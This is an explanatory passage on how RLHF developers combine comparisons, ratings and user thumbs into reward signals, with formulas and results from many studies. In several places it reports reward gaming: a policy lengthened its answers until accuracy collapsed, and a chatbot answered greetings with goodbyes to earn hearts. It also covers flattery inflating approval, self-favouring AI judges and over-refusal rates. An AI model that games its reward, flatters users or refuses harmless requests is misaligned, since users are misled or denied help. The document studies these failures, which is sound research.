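Thumbs are harder to convert because most of them concern different prompts. Pairing a thumbs up on an egg recipe with a thumbs down on a poem would teach the model that egg recipes are better than poems. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suggest an imaginary partner instead. They treat a person's approval of a robot as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. For a chatbot, this gives

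P(thumbs up) = e^r / (e^r + e^(r_expected)) = σ(r − r_expected)

This is the threshold model of thumbs, with the expected reward as the threshold. Each thumb can now be treated as a comparison with what the user expected, but the developer can't observe that expectation. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about such hidden options can lead to a wrong reward. Expectations may also rise as a chatbot improves, just as Knox and Stone's trainers became stricter.

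### Training on one form after another

Sequential training uses each form of feedback without converting it to another. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia first trained a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings, then trained it further on comparisons of the same responses, using the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. This model scored 93.7 on RewardBench, against 93.0 for a model trained only on ratings and 92.7 for one trained only on comparisons.

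The ratings helped more consistently than the comparisons. Starting from the ratings model raised scores for all three comparison losses by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but only training with the scaled loss improved on the ratings model itself. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with no earlier reward training has a high loss at first, so learning the ratings may just provide a better starting point. They also think that ratings and comparisons contain complementary information.

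The team then raised the score to 94.1 by extrapolation, moving the network's weights further in the direction they had changed from the ratings model to the final model. It tried 28 distances, so part of the 0.4-point gain may be luck.

With this approach, the later stage can overwrite what the model learned in the earlier one. Nvidia's Bradley-Terry loss, for example, did nothing to preserve the fixed meaning that the ratings had given the scores. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes the same risk when developers train on demonstrations of good behaviour and then on comparisons. The paper's own method trains on both at once, and it outperformed sequential training in simulated tasks with limited feedback. But it also interprets demonstrations differently, so the order of training may not explain the whole gain.

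For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor dataset, Nvidia used the scaled loss again but skipped the ratings stage, starting instead from a general-purpose Llama model.

### Separate outputs on a shared network

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer, or head, then computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features. A network can have several heads that share the features, each with its own weights and loss.

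Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained language models with two heads. One learned from comparisons, and the other predicted ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The total loss was

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²

with each part averaged over its own dataset. The two datasets don't need to contain the same prompts. A developer could therefore add a third head for thumbs, with cross-entropy as its loss, and wouldn't have to find partners for them.

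The table shows RewardBench scores for models trained on 40,000 comparisons, on HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses, or on both.

| Network | Head tested | Trained on that head's form only | Trained on both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Comparisons | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Ratings | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Ratings | 66.0 | 79.9 |

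The gains are large, but the joint models also trained on more data. A fairer baseline would add the same amount of data in the first form of feedback instead of the second. The ratings heads also improved very little on the hardest chat pairs, by 0.3 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Mistral. With much larger datasets, their scores on those pairs fell.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues controlled for part of this problem by keeping only the rated responses that were also in the comparison data, so the ratings added new labels but no new text. They then used the reward models in PPO and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model, without human judges. Policies trained with the joint model scored higher than those trained with a model that had learned only from comparisons. The comparison head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads, which suggests that the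 ratings helped mainly by improving the shared features.

The paper also reports that a 7-billion-parameter joint model scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter ratings model. Both used HelpSteer2's ratings, but the smaller model also learned from 40,000 comparisons. With the same base model and data as the joint model, a plain average of the predicted ratings scored only 79.9. Reaching the higher score required an additional network, trained on comparisons, to weight each rating.

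Even an unweighted sum of the losses depends on the choice of rating scale. Stretching the scale from 0–4 to 0–10 multiplies every squared error by 6.25, which gives the ratings more influence over the shared features. The two heads have no common unit and can rank the same responses differently. PPO needs one number, so the developer has to choose one head or add the outputs of both. Adding them raises the same problems as adding the scores of separate reward models.

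### One reward for every judgement

A joint likelihood avoids this choice because it uses the same reward r to predict every form:

comparison: P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

rating: P(rating is k) = σ(c_k − r) − σ(c_(k−1) − r)

thumb: P(thumbs up) = σ(r − t)

As before, c_k is a cutpoint between two ratings, and t is the single cutpoint for thumbs. If the judgements are independent once the rewards are known, the probability of the whole dataset is a product:

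L = Π P(each comparison) · Π P(each rating) · Π P(each thumb)

Training minimises −log L, which is the sum of the usual losses for the three forms.

Suppose the cutpoints are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so a rating of 4 covers perceived qualities from 1 to 3. Egg recipes A and B both get a 4, and A beats B in a comparison. The table shows how well different rewards fit these three judgements.

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of both ratings | Probability that A wins | Joint likelihood |
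|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.214 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.194 | 0.731 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.881 | 0.128 |
| 12.5 | 11.5 | almost 0 | 0.731 | almost 0 |

The ratings alone would give both recipes a reward of 2, but the comparison separates them. A single comparison alone would always favour a larger difference, but with the ratings included, the best-fitting difference is about 1.2. The ratings also fix the level of the rewards, since adding 10 to both wouldn't affect the comparison but would make two ratings of 4 almost impossible.

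Now suppose a user gives B a thumbs down and the cutpoint for thumbs is 2. The probability of a thumbs down is 50% if B's reward is 2 and 62% if it is 1.5. The joint likelihood becomes 0.053 if both rewards are 2 and 0.088 if A's is 2.5 and B's is 1.5. The thumbs down on B is therefore further evidence that A has the higher reward, even though A received no thumb itself.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use a model of this kind to choose the best items from a large pool. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the model infers that A is probably better than D, and a later thumb on B changes its estimates of all four. They recommend collecting thumbs first to find the good items, then comparisons to rank them. They also warn against counting information about the pool's average quality as a benefit of thumbs, because adding the same amount to every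 reward doesn't change which items are best.

Image researchers already fit one quality score to both people's ratings and their comparisons. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) assumes that a rating is a linear function of the quality that comparisons measure, and *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) adapts the method to the Bradley-Terry model for compressed video. A linear function needs fewer parameters than cutpoints but treats the steps of the rating scale as evenly spaced. The Mallows-Binomial, an earlier model of rankings and ratings discussed in *Modeling Preferences* (2023), doesn't suit chatbot feedback because it can't accept pairwise comparisons or judges who saw different items, both of which are normal in that feedback.

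### Feedback as a choice between options

The idea of treating a thumb as a comparison with an imaginary response comes from a more general framework, reward-rational choice. Jeon and colleagues describe each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. In a comparison, the options are the two responses. When someone switches off a robot, the options are to stop it or let it continue. A developer who can list the options for a new form of feedback can add it to the joint likelihood.

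Brown and colleagues note, however, that a single choice can't represent a ranking or several equally good options, and they extend the framework to sets of choices that together describe a partial order.

The framework also lets researchers compare how informative different forms of feedback are. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much each form narrowed the range of possible rewards in a small navigation task. Demonstrations narrowed it most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each one rules out many alternatives, but comparisons narrowed it most when feedback was unlimited. The analysis assumes that people make no mistakes, and it doesn't cover ratings or thumbs.

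### Setting the noise level of each form

The formulas above assume that people are equally inconsistent in every form of feedback. Khorasani and colleagues divided reward differences by a noise level, q, that varied between prompts. A joint model can have a separate q for each form of feedback, and also divide the distances between rewards and cutpoints by q. Doubling all the rewards, cutpoints and noise levels changes no prediction, so the developer sets one noise level to 1 and estimates the others relative to it. For example, if the noise level for comparisons is set to 1, and comparisons indicate a reward difference of 1 between two responses whose log-odds of a thumbs up differ by only 0.5, then the noise level for thumbs is 2. This estimate requires both forms of feedback on the same or similar responses.

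If the assumed noise, q, is too low, annotators' mistakes have too much influence on the reward model. Suppose A's reward is 4 higher than B's, and an annotator picks B by accident. The gradient pushing the two rewards together has a magnitude of 0.98 when q is 1 and 0.18 when q is 4.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how wrong assumptions about noise in the feedback affect reward learning. They used simulated navigation tasks with comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops. Assuming too little noise did much more harm than assuming too much. To estimate the noise, they collected feedback on tasks where the reward was already known, with five queries for each of four rewards. The estimates worked almost as well as the true noise levels.

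A chatbot developer could do something similar by giving annotators some pairs with one right and one wrong answer. But people may be more consistent about arithmetic than about tact, so this check could underestimate the noise.

### When one form outnumbers another

Each judgement adds a term to the likelihood, so a plentiful form of feedback can outweigh a scarce one. Suppose response A flatters the user and response B points out the user's mistake. Of 100 annotators who compare them, 80 choose B. Each response also has 10,000 thumbs, 90% of them up for A and 80% for B. The comparisons alone put B's reward ahead by 1.39, and the thumbs alone put A's ahead by 0.81. Fitting both together with equal noise levels puts A's ahead by 0.73, so the comparisons have hardly any effect.

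The large number of thumbs would be an advantage if they contained only random errors, because random errors average out and bias does not. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that more data from a biased judge only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

A developer can multiply the comparison loss by a weight. In this example, a weight of 100 puts B ahead by 0.84. The developer can't determine the right weight from the data, because it depends on whose judgement they trust. Averaging the loss within each form of feedback, as Zhang and colleagues do, also sets a weight. With 100 comparisons and 20,000 thumbs, it gives each comparison 200 times the weight of a thumb.

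Katoch and colleagues include a weight ω in their joint likelihood of comparisons and ratings:

L = (likelihood of comparisons)^ω · (likelihood of ratings)^(1 − ω)

They set ω to 0.5, which weights every judgement equally, so each form's influence depends on how many judgements it has. They deal with bias mainly by modelling it directly. They fitted the joint model to GPT-4's judgements of other chatbots on MT Bench, with extra terms for influences such as response length. GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.41 in log-odds, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% win rate. It also favoured longer responses. Correcting for bias reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models in the ranking.

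For thumbs, a similar correction would be

P(thumbs up) = σ(r + b · flattery − t)

where b is the learned effect of flattery on users' reactions. The reward r then no longer includes that effect. This works only if the developer knows which quality to correct for, can measure it, and has enough comparisons to separate its effect on thumbs from its effect on the reward.

### When users and annotators value different things

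The bias correction assumes that the annotators are right about flattery. But users may have good reasons to disagree with annotators, for example if they want a short answer and the annotators reward a thorough one. No single reward then fits both groups, so fitting the joint likelihood produces a compromise that depends on how many judgements each group gave.

Learning the noise levels doesn't solve this. At any noise level, the response with the higher reward has more than a 50% chance of winning, so noise can explain a weak preference but not an opposite one. In the flattery example, the model has to fit either the comparisons or the thumbs as almost random. Doing this to 100 comparisons reduces the likelihood much less than doing it to 20,000 thumbs, so training assigns the high noise level to the comparisons.

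*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives each person a separate noise level but keeps one reward for everyone, so it has the same limit. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that different types of people have different rewards, and infers a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. This is better suited to a chatbot that adapts to each user than to one with a single policy for everyone.

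### Judgements that repeat each other

Multiplying the terms in the joint likelihood also assumes that judgements are independent once the rewards are known. That is doubtful for data like Nvidia's, where the same annotators gave both forms of judgement in one sitting.

Suppose an annotator rates A 4 and B 3, then chooses A over B. With the cutpoints from the egg example, the ratings alone give a reward difference of 2, and adding the comparison raises it to about 2.4. If the annotator chose A only to be consistent with the ratings, the choice adds no new information and the increase is unjustified. A developer can avoid this by collecting each form of feedback from different people, or reduce the effect by giving repeated judgements less weight.

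Thumbs can also depend on one another. If someone gives a thumbs up to every message in a long conversation, each one adds a term to the likelihood, even though together they may express only one opinion.

### Tests in simulated control tasks

Two studies have combined more forms of feedback than Zhang and colleagues did, but they covered robot control, driving and simple games instead of chat. In both studies, programs generated the feedback from known rewards, so all the forms measured the same quality by design.

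In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six forms of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten tasks. They trained a separate reward model on each form, averaged the six models' rewards, and used the average as the reward in PPO. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the averaged reward worked as well as the reward from the best single form. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it worked no better than the reward from a typical single form and sometimes worse. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the more confident models, but noted that the confidence estimates may have been unreliable. In preliminary tests, carefully chosen subsets of the forms worked better than all six combined.

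Averaging separately trained models doesn't test the joint likelihood, because nothing makes the models share a scale. Baur and colleagues tested it more directly with MAVRL, which learns one reward from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stop signals, with a separate likelihood for each. The table shows the results for comparisons and ratings, averaged over ten runs. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward.

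| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 91.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 58.8 | 82.3 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 90.0 |
| Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm upwards) | 74.4 | 99.2 | 84.3 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 56.6 | 73.3 |

The combination beat both single forms in four of the six tasks, but on Acrobot it did much worse than ratings alone. The combination had twice as many judgements as either single form. With the total number of judgements fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single form in the three tasks without grids. In the grid tasks, using one informative form for all the judgements often did better than mixing forms.

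Fitting one reward also worked better than averaging separate ones. On the grid with a cliff, MAVRL with all four forms of feedback scored 100, while the average of separately trained models scored 54.9. On LunarLander, MAVRL scored 93.5 and the averaged models scored 59.9.

Baur and colleagues say MAVRL needs no hand-set weights between forms of feedback, because the likelihoods determine how much each form counts. But their printed objective averages the loss within each form instead of adding it up over all the judgements. If the code does the same, it gives the single demonstration in each grid as much weight as all 64 comparisons combined.

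The researchers also tested what happens when the assumed noise is wrong. In two of the grids, they made the comparisons noisier than assumed. A reward learned from comparisons alone kept 79% of its performance in one grid and 25% in the other, while the reward learned from all four forms of feedback kept 90% in both. Noisier ratings had no effect on the combined reward. But the other forms could not make up for corrupted demonstrations, which reduced the combined reward's performance to between 38% and 50%.

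## Combining separate reward signals during PPO training

Instead of fitting one reward model to every judgement, a developer can train a separate model on each form of feedback and add up their scores during PPO. The usual way is a weighted sum. With a comparison-trained reward r and a thumbs classifier's probability p, it might be

reward = 0.7 · r + 0.3 · p

A signal's influence on the sum depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary between responses. If thumbs up are rare, r might have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and p only 0.01. The comparison part of the sum then typically varies by 0.7, and the thumbs part by 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003. Comparisons therefore have over 200 times the influence of thumbs, although their weight is only a little more than twice as large. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, gives the general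 rule that the component with the highest variance can dominate the sum even when the developer has given the others substantial weights.

### Putting the signals on one scale

The standard remedy is to subtract each signal's mean and divide by its standard deviation before adding the signals. Both then have a standard deviation of 1, so they contribute in proportion to their weights, 0.7 and 0.3. For the thumbs signal, this has the same effect as raising the weight on the raw probability from 0.3 to 30.

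The scale used for the thumbs score can affect which response PPO favours. Suppose egg recipe A has a comparison reward of 1.5 and a 2% chance of a thumbs up, and recipe B has a comparison reward of 0.5 and a 5% chance. The table shows A's lead over B for three ways of scoring the thumbs.

| Thumbs score | A's lead from comparisons | A's lead from thumbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.69 |
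| Log-odds | 0.70 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| Standardised probability | 0.70 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

Log-odds are the natural choice if the developer accepts the threshold model of thumbs, because under that model they have the same unit as Bradley-Terry rewards. Standardising gives each signal a fixed amount of influence, whether or not its differences matter.

The standard deviation should also be computed within prompts, because offsets that vary between prompts inflate the standard deviation of the whole dataset. For example, if the offsets raise the comparison reward's standard deviation from 1 to 3.2, dividing by it shrinks that reward's part of the sum from 0.7 to 0.22, which is less than the thumbs part.

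*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) reviews the weaknesses of other ways of rescaling. Replacing scores with ranks avoids mismatches of scale but discards the size of the differences. Rescaling each signal to run from 0 to 1 makes it sensitive to outliers. If three responses score 3, 2.9 and 2.8 and a fourth scores −10, the first three all land between 0.98 and 1.

*PEBS* (2026) warns that differences in how raters use the scale also distort the total when a developer adds up ratings of several attributes. Its correction for these differences leaves the order of every pair unchanged, so it can help only by changing the size of the scores. In a PPO test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting model reached 1.0, while training on the corrected reward remained stable. Because the test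 used only one reward model, it supports the general point that PPO depends on the size of scores but provides little evidence about sums.

### How the balance drifts

Scaling factors measured before training reflect only the starting model's responses. As the policy improves, nearly all its recipes may become good, and the comparison reward's standard deviation might fall from 1 to 0.25. The policy might also start ending some answers with a friendly line that users like, which doubles the standard deviation of the thumbs score to 0.02. With the original scaling factors and weights, the comparison part would then have a standard deviation of 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.18, and the thumbs part 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. Thumbs would have more than three times as much influence as comparisons.

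A developer can prevent this by measuring the spread again in every batch. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does so for two secondary rewards, then adds each, with a weight of 0.1, to its main reward, which comes from pairwise judgements. But if the comparison reward's spread has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value, rescaling by the new spread multiplies the remaining differences by four, including any that are reward model errors.

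### When some responses lack a signal

Offsets are harmless in a weighted sum as long as every response to a prompt gets every signal, but they distort the comparison if different models score different responses to the same prompt. Suppose a thumbs model would give both egg recipes log-odds of 2.2, and a ratings model would give both a 4. If the developer sends short answers to the thumbs model and long ones to the ratings model, the short recipe gets 2.2 and the long one gets 4. Although each model would score the two recipes equally, the ideal policy with β at 1 multiplies the long recipe's odds against the short one by e^1.8, or about 6, because long answers go to the model that gives higher scores.

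Choosing the scorer at random would avoid this bias. Each response's average reward would then be the same mixture of its two scores, and the gap of 1.8 would only add noise. But a developer can usually run every reward model on every response, even if people never gave that kind of feedback on it.

Some signals make sense only for certain responses. *PAPO* (2026) trains a model on reasoning problems with a right-or-wrong reward for every answer and a reasoning-quality score for correct answers only. It converts each signal to an advantage before adding them. Suppose two of four answers are right, with reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Standardising correctness gives the right answers +1 and the wrong ones −1. Standardising the reasoning scores among the right answers gives +1 and −1, and the wrong answers, which have no reasoning score, get 0. The totals are 2 and 0 for the right answers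 and −1 for each wrong one. If the developer doubles the weight on reasoning, the totals become 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the correct answer with weaker reasoning gets the same advantage as the wrong answers.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a plain weighted sum of the reward signals. They have tested log-sigmoid transformation and reward thresholds with PPO, but have tested separate prompt sets and per-signal normalisation mainly with other algorithms.

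### Transforming rewards before adding them

To stop a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward in three steps. They choose a reference reward for each prompt and quality, subtract it from the response's reward, and pass the result through the logarithm of the logistic function. The combined reward for two qualities is

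u = log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂)

Each σ is the probability that the response beats the reference on one quality. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, u is the log of the probability that it beats the reference on both. With β at 1, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by this joint probability, e^u.

In the paper's example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 45% chance on one quality and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the log-odds gives both responses the same score, 4.39. The joint probability of beating the reference on both qualities is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so the transformed reward is higher for the first.

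The transformation also limits the reward for improving an already good response. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's odds in the ideal policy by 10 with raw rewards but by only 1.01 with transformed ones. When a response is well below the reference, improving it raises the transformed reward almost as much as the raw reward.

The reference must be subtracted before the log-sigmoid is applied because the function is curved, so adding the same offset to two rewards changes the difference between their transformed values. Without the subtraction, rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 differ by 0.27 after the log-sigmoid. If the model's offset for the prompt were 10 lower, they would differ by 1.00, and if it were 10 higher, by almost nothing. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to PPO's results,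 and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made them worse.

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on two comparison-trained rewards, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. They counted how often a response beat the starting model's median on both qualities, according to a larger reward model. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the baseline at every level of KL divergence. The gap was widest at high divergence, where the baseline's results got worse as the policy moved further from the starting model. In experiments with one reward at a time, the transformation also made the policy less likely to format everything as a list or to tell users to consult a professional.

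The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the two small ones, so it may share some of their errors. The references also need tuning. For the helpfulness reference, the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of the 75th percentile of their rewards. A lower reference would have made the helpfulness reward level off sooner and shifted training towards harmlessness, so choosing references partly replaces choosing weights.

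Thumbs fit this scheme easily, since a classifier's log σ(s) is already the log-probability of a thumbs up. But if thumbs up are rare, the reward never levels off. Raising the chance of a thumbs up from 2% to 5% adds 0.92 to the log-probability, almost as much as the 0.95 it adds to the log-odds. The developer would therefore need a reference for thumbs too, such as the log-odds of a typical good response to the same prompt.

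### Setting a threshold for each reward

A reward model may track quality only up to a certain score, beyond which a higher reward goes with lower quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this score the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their best-performing methods keep the policy as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each reward up to its proxy point, instead of maximising a sum of the rewards.

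The weights adjust themselves during training:

new weight = old weight + step size · (threshold − current average reward)

If the thumbs reward has an average of 0.6, a threshold of 1 and a step size of 0.5, its weight rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If the average later reaches 1.2, the weight falls by 0.10. The practical version also limits how large the weights can get. Each reward has its own advantage, as does staying near the starting model, and PPO uses a weighted sum of these advantages.

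The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, which wrote the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with the real reply, and the other checked whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. Over five runs, the threshold methods scored higher than PPO with fixed weights when both approaches had ten preliminary runs for tuning. They were also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Thresholds found for both rewards together worked better than those found for each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated.

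The experiments used no human feedback and measured quality by averaging other automatic metrics. Finding a proxy point requires a trusted measure of quality during training, which for a chatbot would mean regularly paying people to judge responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model based on a language model, but it used only one reward, so it doesn't test the method for combining signals.

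A threshold on a comparison-trained reward also depends on the prompts, because the average reward over a fixed set of prompts includes the average of their offsets. This does no harm if the developer measured the threshold on the same mix of prompts. If the mix changes, the same threshold can correspond to higher or lower quality.

### Giving each reward its own prompts

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) sorted prompts into five tasks: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and code, user engagement, and harmful requests. Each task had one reward model, so the method did not add several rewards for the same response. Each task also had its own limit on KL divergence and, in most cases, automatic judges that checked responses for faults such as wrong answers. At each step, the method computed an update for every task and added the updates with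 fixed weights.

Only one reward model scores the answers to each prompt, so any constant offset in its scores cancels out. But the tasks train the same network, so a cheerful tone learned on engagement prompts can spread to medical ones. Each task's relative weight also depends on the size of its rewards. To control that size, one of Meta's algorithms replaces each reward with the probability that the answer beats a baseline answer to the same prompt.

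The engagement reward uses another way to turn thumbs into comparisons. Annotators chatted with a model and liked or disliked its responses, and the team trained a classifier on their reactions. A Llama model then wrote four responses to each of about 130,000 prompts, and the classifier scored them. The team labelled the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and trained a Bradley-Terry model on these pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but the classifier's errors carry over into the labels.

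Meta compared three of its own algorithms with PPO, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The PPO run used one reward model trained on all the comparison data combined. The table shows the results for PPO and for CRPG, the Meta algorithm most similar to PPO.

| Measure | PPO, one merged reward | CRPG, separate rewards and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 24.3 | 31.2 |
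| Engagement score | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unsafe responses | 3% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 12% | 4% |
| HumanEval (programming), no examples | 0.6% | 76% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 66% | 71% |

The collapse in programming without examples is weak evidence against merging rewards, because CRPG's scores on that task also fell after 180 steps when Xu and colleagues removed its judges but kept the separate prompts and reward models. The judges, which ran the code, therefore prevented the collapse. The PPO baseline also lacked CRPG's rescaled rewards and task-specific settings, so the comparison can't show how much separate prompts helped. The two methods tied on engagement, where the separate reward should have had the clearest advantage. The engagement score came from the same classifier that had labelled the training pairs, so it isn't independent evidence of what users like.

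Han and colleagues used a variant of this framework for Meta's heart reactions. Their algorithm sampled four responses to each prompt and trained the policy on the one it selected, so it wasn't PPO either.

### Normalising each signal's advantage

With several rewards, GRPO normally adds them and then standardises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can erase differences between responses. Suppose two rewards are each 0 or 1. If one response gets a total of 0 and another gets 1, GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages are the same if the better response earns both rewards, for a total of 2.

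GDPO reverses the order. For each prompt, it standardises every reward separately and then adds the results:

advantage = w₁ · (r₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + w₂ · (r₂ − mean₂) / sd₂

With equal weights, a response that beats the other response on both rewards now gets an advantage of 2, and one that wins on one reward and ties on the second gets 1. A last step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The method removes each signal's offset and scale for every prompt, so it also handles drift.

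Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct use and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems with a limit on answer length, GDPO usually kept more answers within the limit and was more accurate in most tests. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the easier MATH benchmark, it scored 93.9% with GDPO and 94.1% with GRPO.

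These rewards all came from automatic checks, but work on image generators comes closer to mixing comparisons with binary labels. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a comparison-trained reward with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the picture matches the request. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. The two can therefore improve together, though a well-tuned weighted sum might have achieved the same. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also standardises each reward separately, and adds a veto against reward hacking and a rule that chooses which rewards apply to each prompt.

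Dividing by each signal's spread has the same drawback as in ordinary GRPO, but now a trivial difference in one signal can cancel a serious one in another. Suppose the earlier medicine answers got their rewards of 3 and −5 from comparisons, and users have a 2.1% chance of approving of the dangerous answer and a 2.0% chance of approving of the other. GDPO turns the comparison rewards into +1 and −1 and the thumbs rewards into −1 and +1. With equal weights, the advantages cancel, so training doesn't discourage the dangerous dose. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning routes for vehicles, similarly warns that this kind of division can distort training when the scales of the rewards express priorities.

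Mismatched scales are a problem for PPO too. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which also normalises several objectives, cites evidence that PPO is sensitive to the scale of its reward. But a standard PPO critic predicts only the total reward, so normalising each signal's advantage would require a critic for each signal or several responses to each prompt.

### Competition under one KL penalty

Even well-scaled signals can compete, because PPO applies a single KL penalty to the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues repeat an earlier comparison of KL divergence to a resource that training uses up to gain reward. Han and colleagues similarly attribute trade-offs between their rewards to a constant "optimization budget".

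A simple model shows how the budget gets divided. Suppose both signals are standardised and follow a joint normal distribution over the starting model's responses, and the developer allows a KL divergence of K. The ideal policy then raises each signal's average by

gain = √(2K) · (correlation between the signal and the weighted sum)

With K at 0.5, training on comparisons alone would raise the comparison reward by 1 standard deviation. The table shows the gains with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

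| Correlation between the signals | Gain in comparison reward | Gain in thumbs reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| −0.5 | 0.90 | −0.08 |

If the signals agree, most of the movement helps both. If they conflict, the thumbs reward can fall even though its weight is positive.

How much the thumbs and comparison signals compete depends partly on how the developer sets β, the KL penalty coefficient. With a fixed β and independent signals, adding thumbs wouldn't reduce the ideal policy's gain on comparisons. It would move the policy further from the starting model, where the reward models' scores are less reliable. If the developer limits that movement, for example with a controller that raises β or by stopping at a chosen divergence, improving on one signal leaves less room to improve on the other.

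Some improvements also require a much smaller change from the starting model than others. If the starting model ends 20% of its answers with a friendly line, raising that share to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.15. If it solves a hard problem only 1% of the time, reaching 90% requires at least 3.82. The friendly line is also easier to learn, because PPO samples it often from the start and it can work on almost any prompt. Most of the model's early change can therefore come from an easy signal.

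In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, both GRPO and GDPO raised the reward for short answers close to its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while the reward for correct answers fell at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

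Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When short answers earned the length reward only if they were correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *PAPO* reports a more extreme case of a model optimizing an easy reward at the expense of accuracy. With the reasoning score as the only reward, answers grew longer after step 300, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps. Multiplying the reasoning score by the right-or-wrong reward, so that wrong answers earned nothing, prevented the collapse.

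Han and colleagues suggest a similar condition for user reactions, counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. Helpfulness scores from comparisons have a different offset for each prompt, so the threshold would have to be the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

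## What happened when chatbots were trained on user reactions

Training on the heart reward led Meta's chatbot to answer some greetings with a goodbye. Users often tap the heart to close a pleasant conversation, so the classifier gave high scores to messages that sounded like the end of one.

A reaction records whether the user approves of a response when they rate it. The user often can't know yet whether a factual answer is right or whether the advice will work, so approval can differ from both accuracy and later benefit.

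### Approval in the moment

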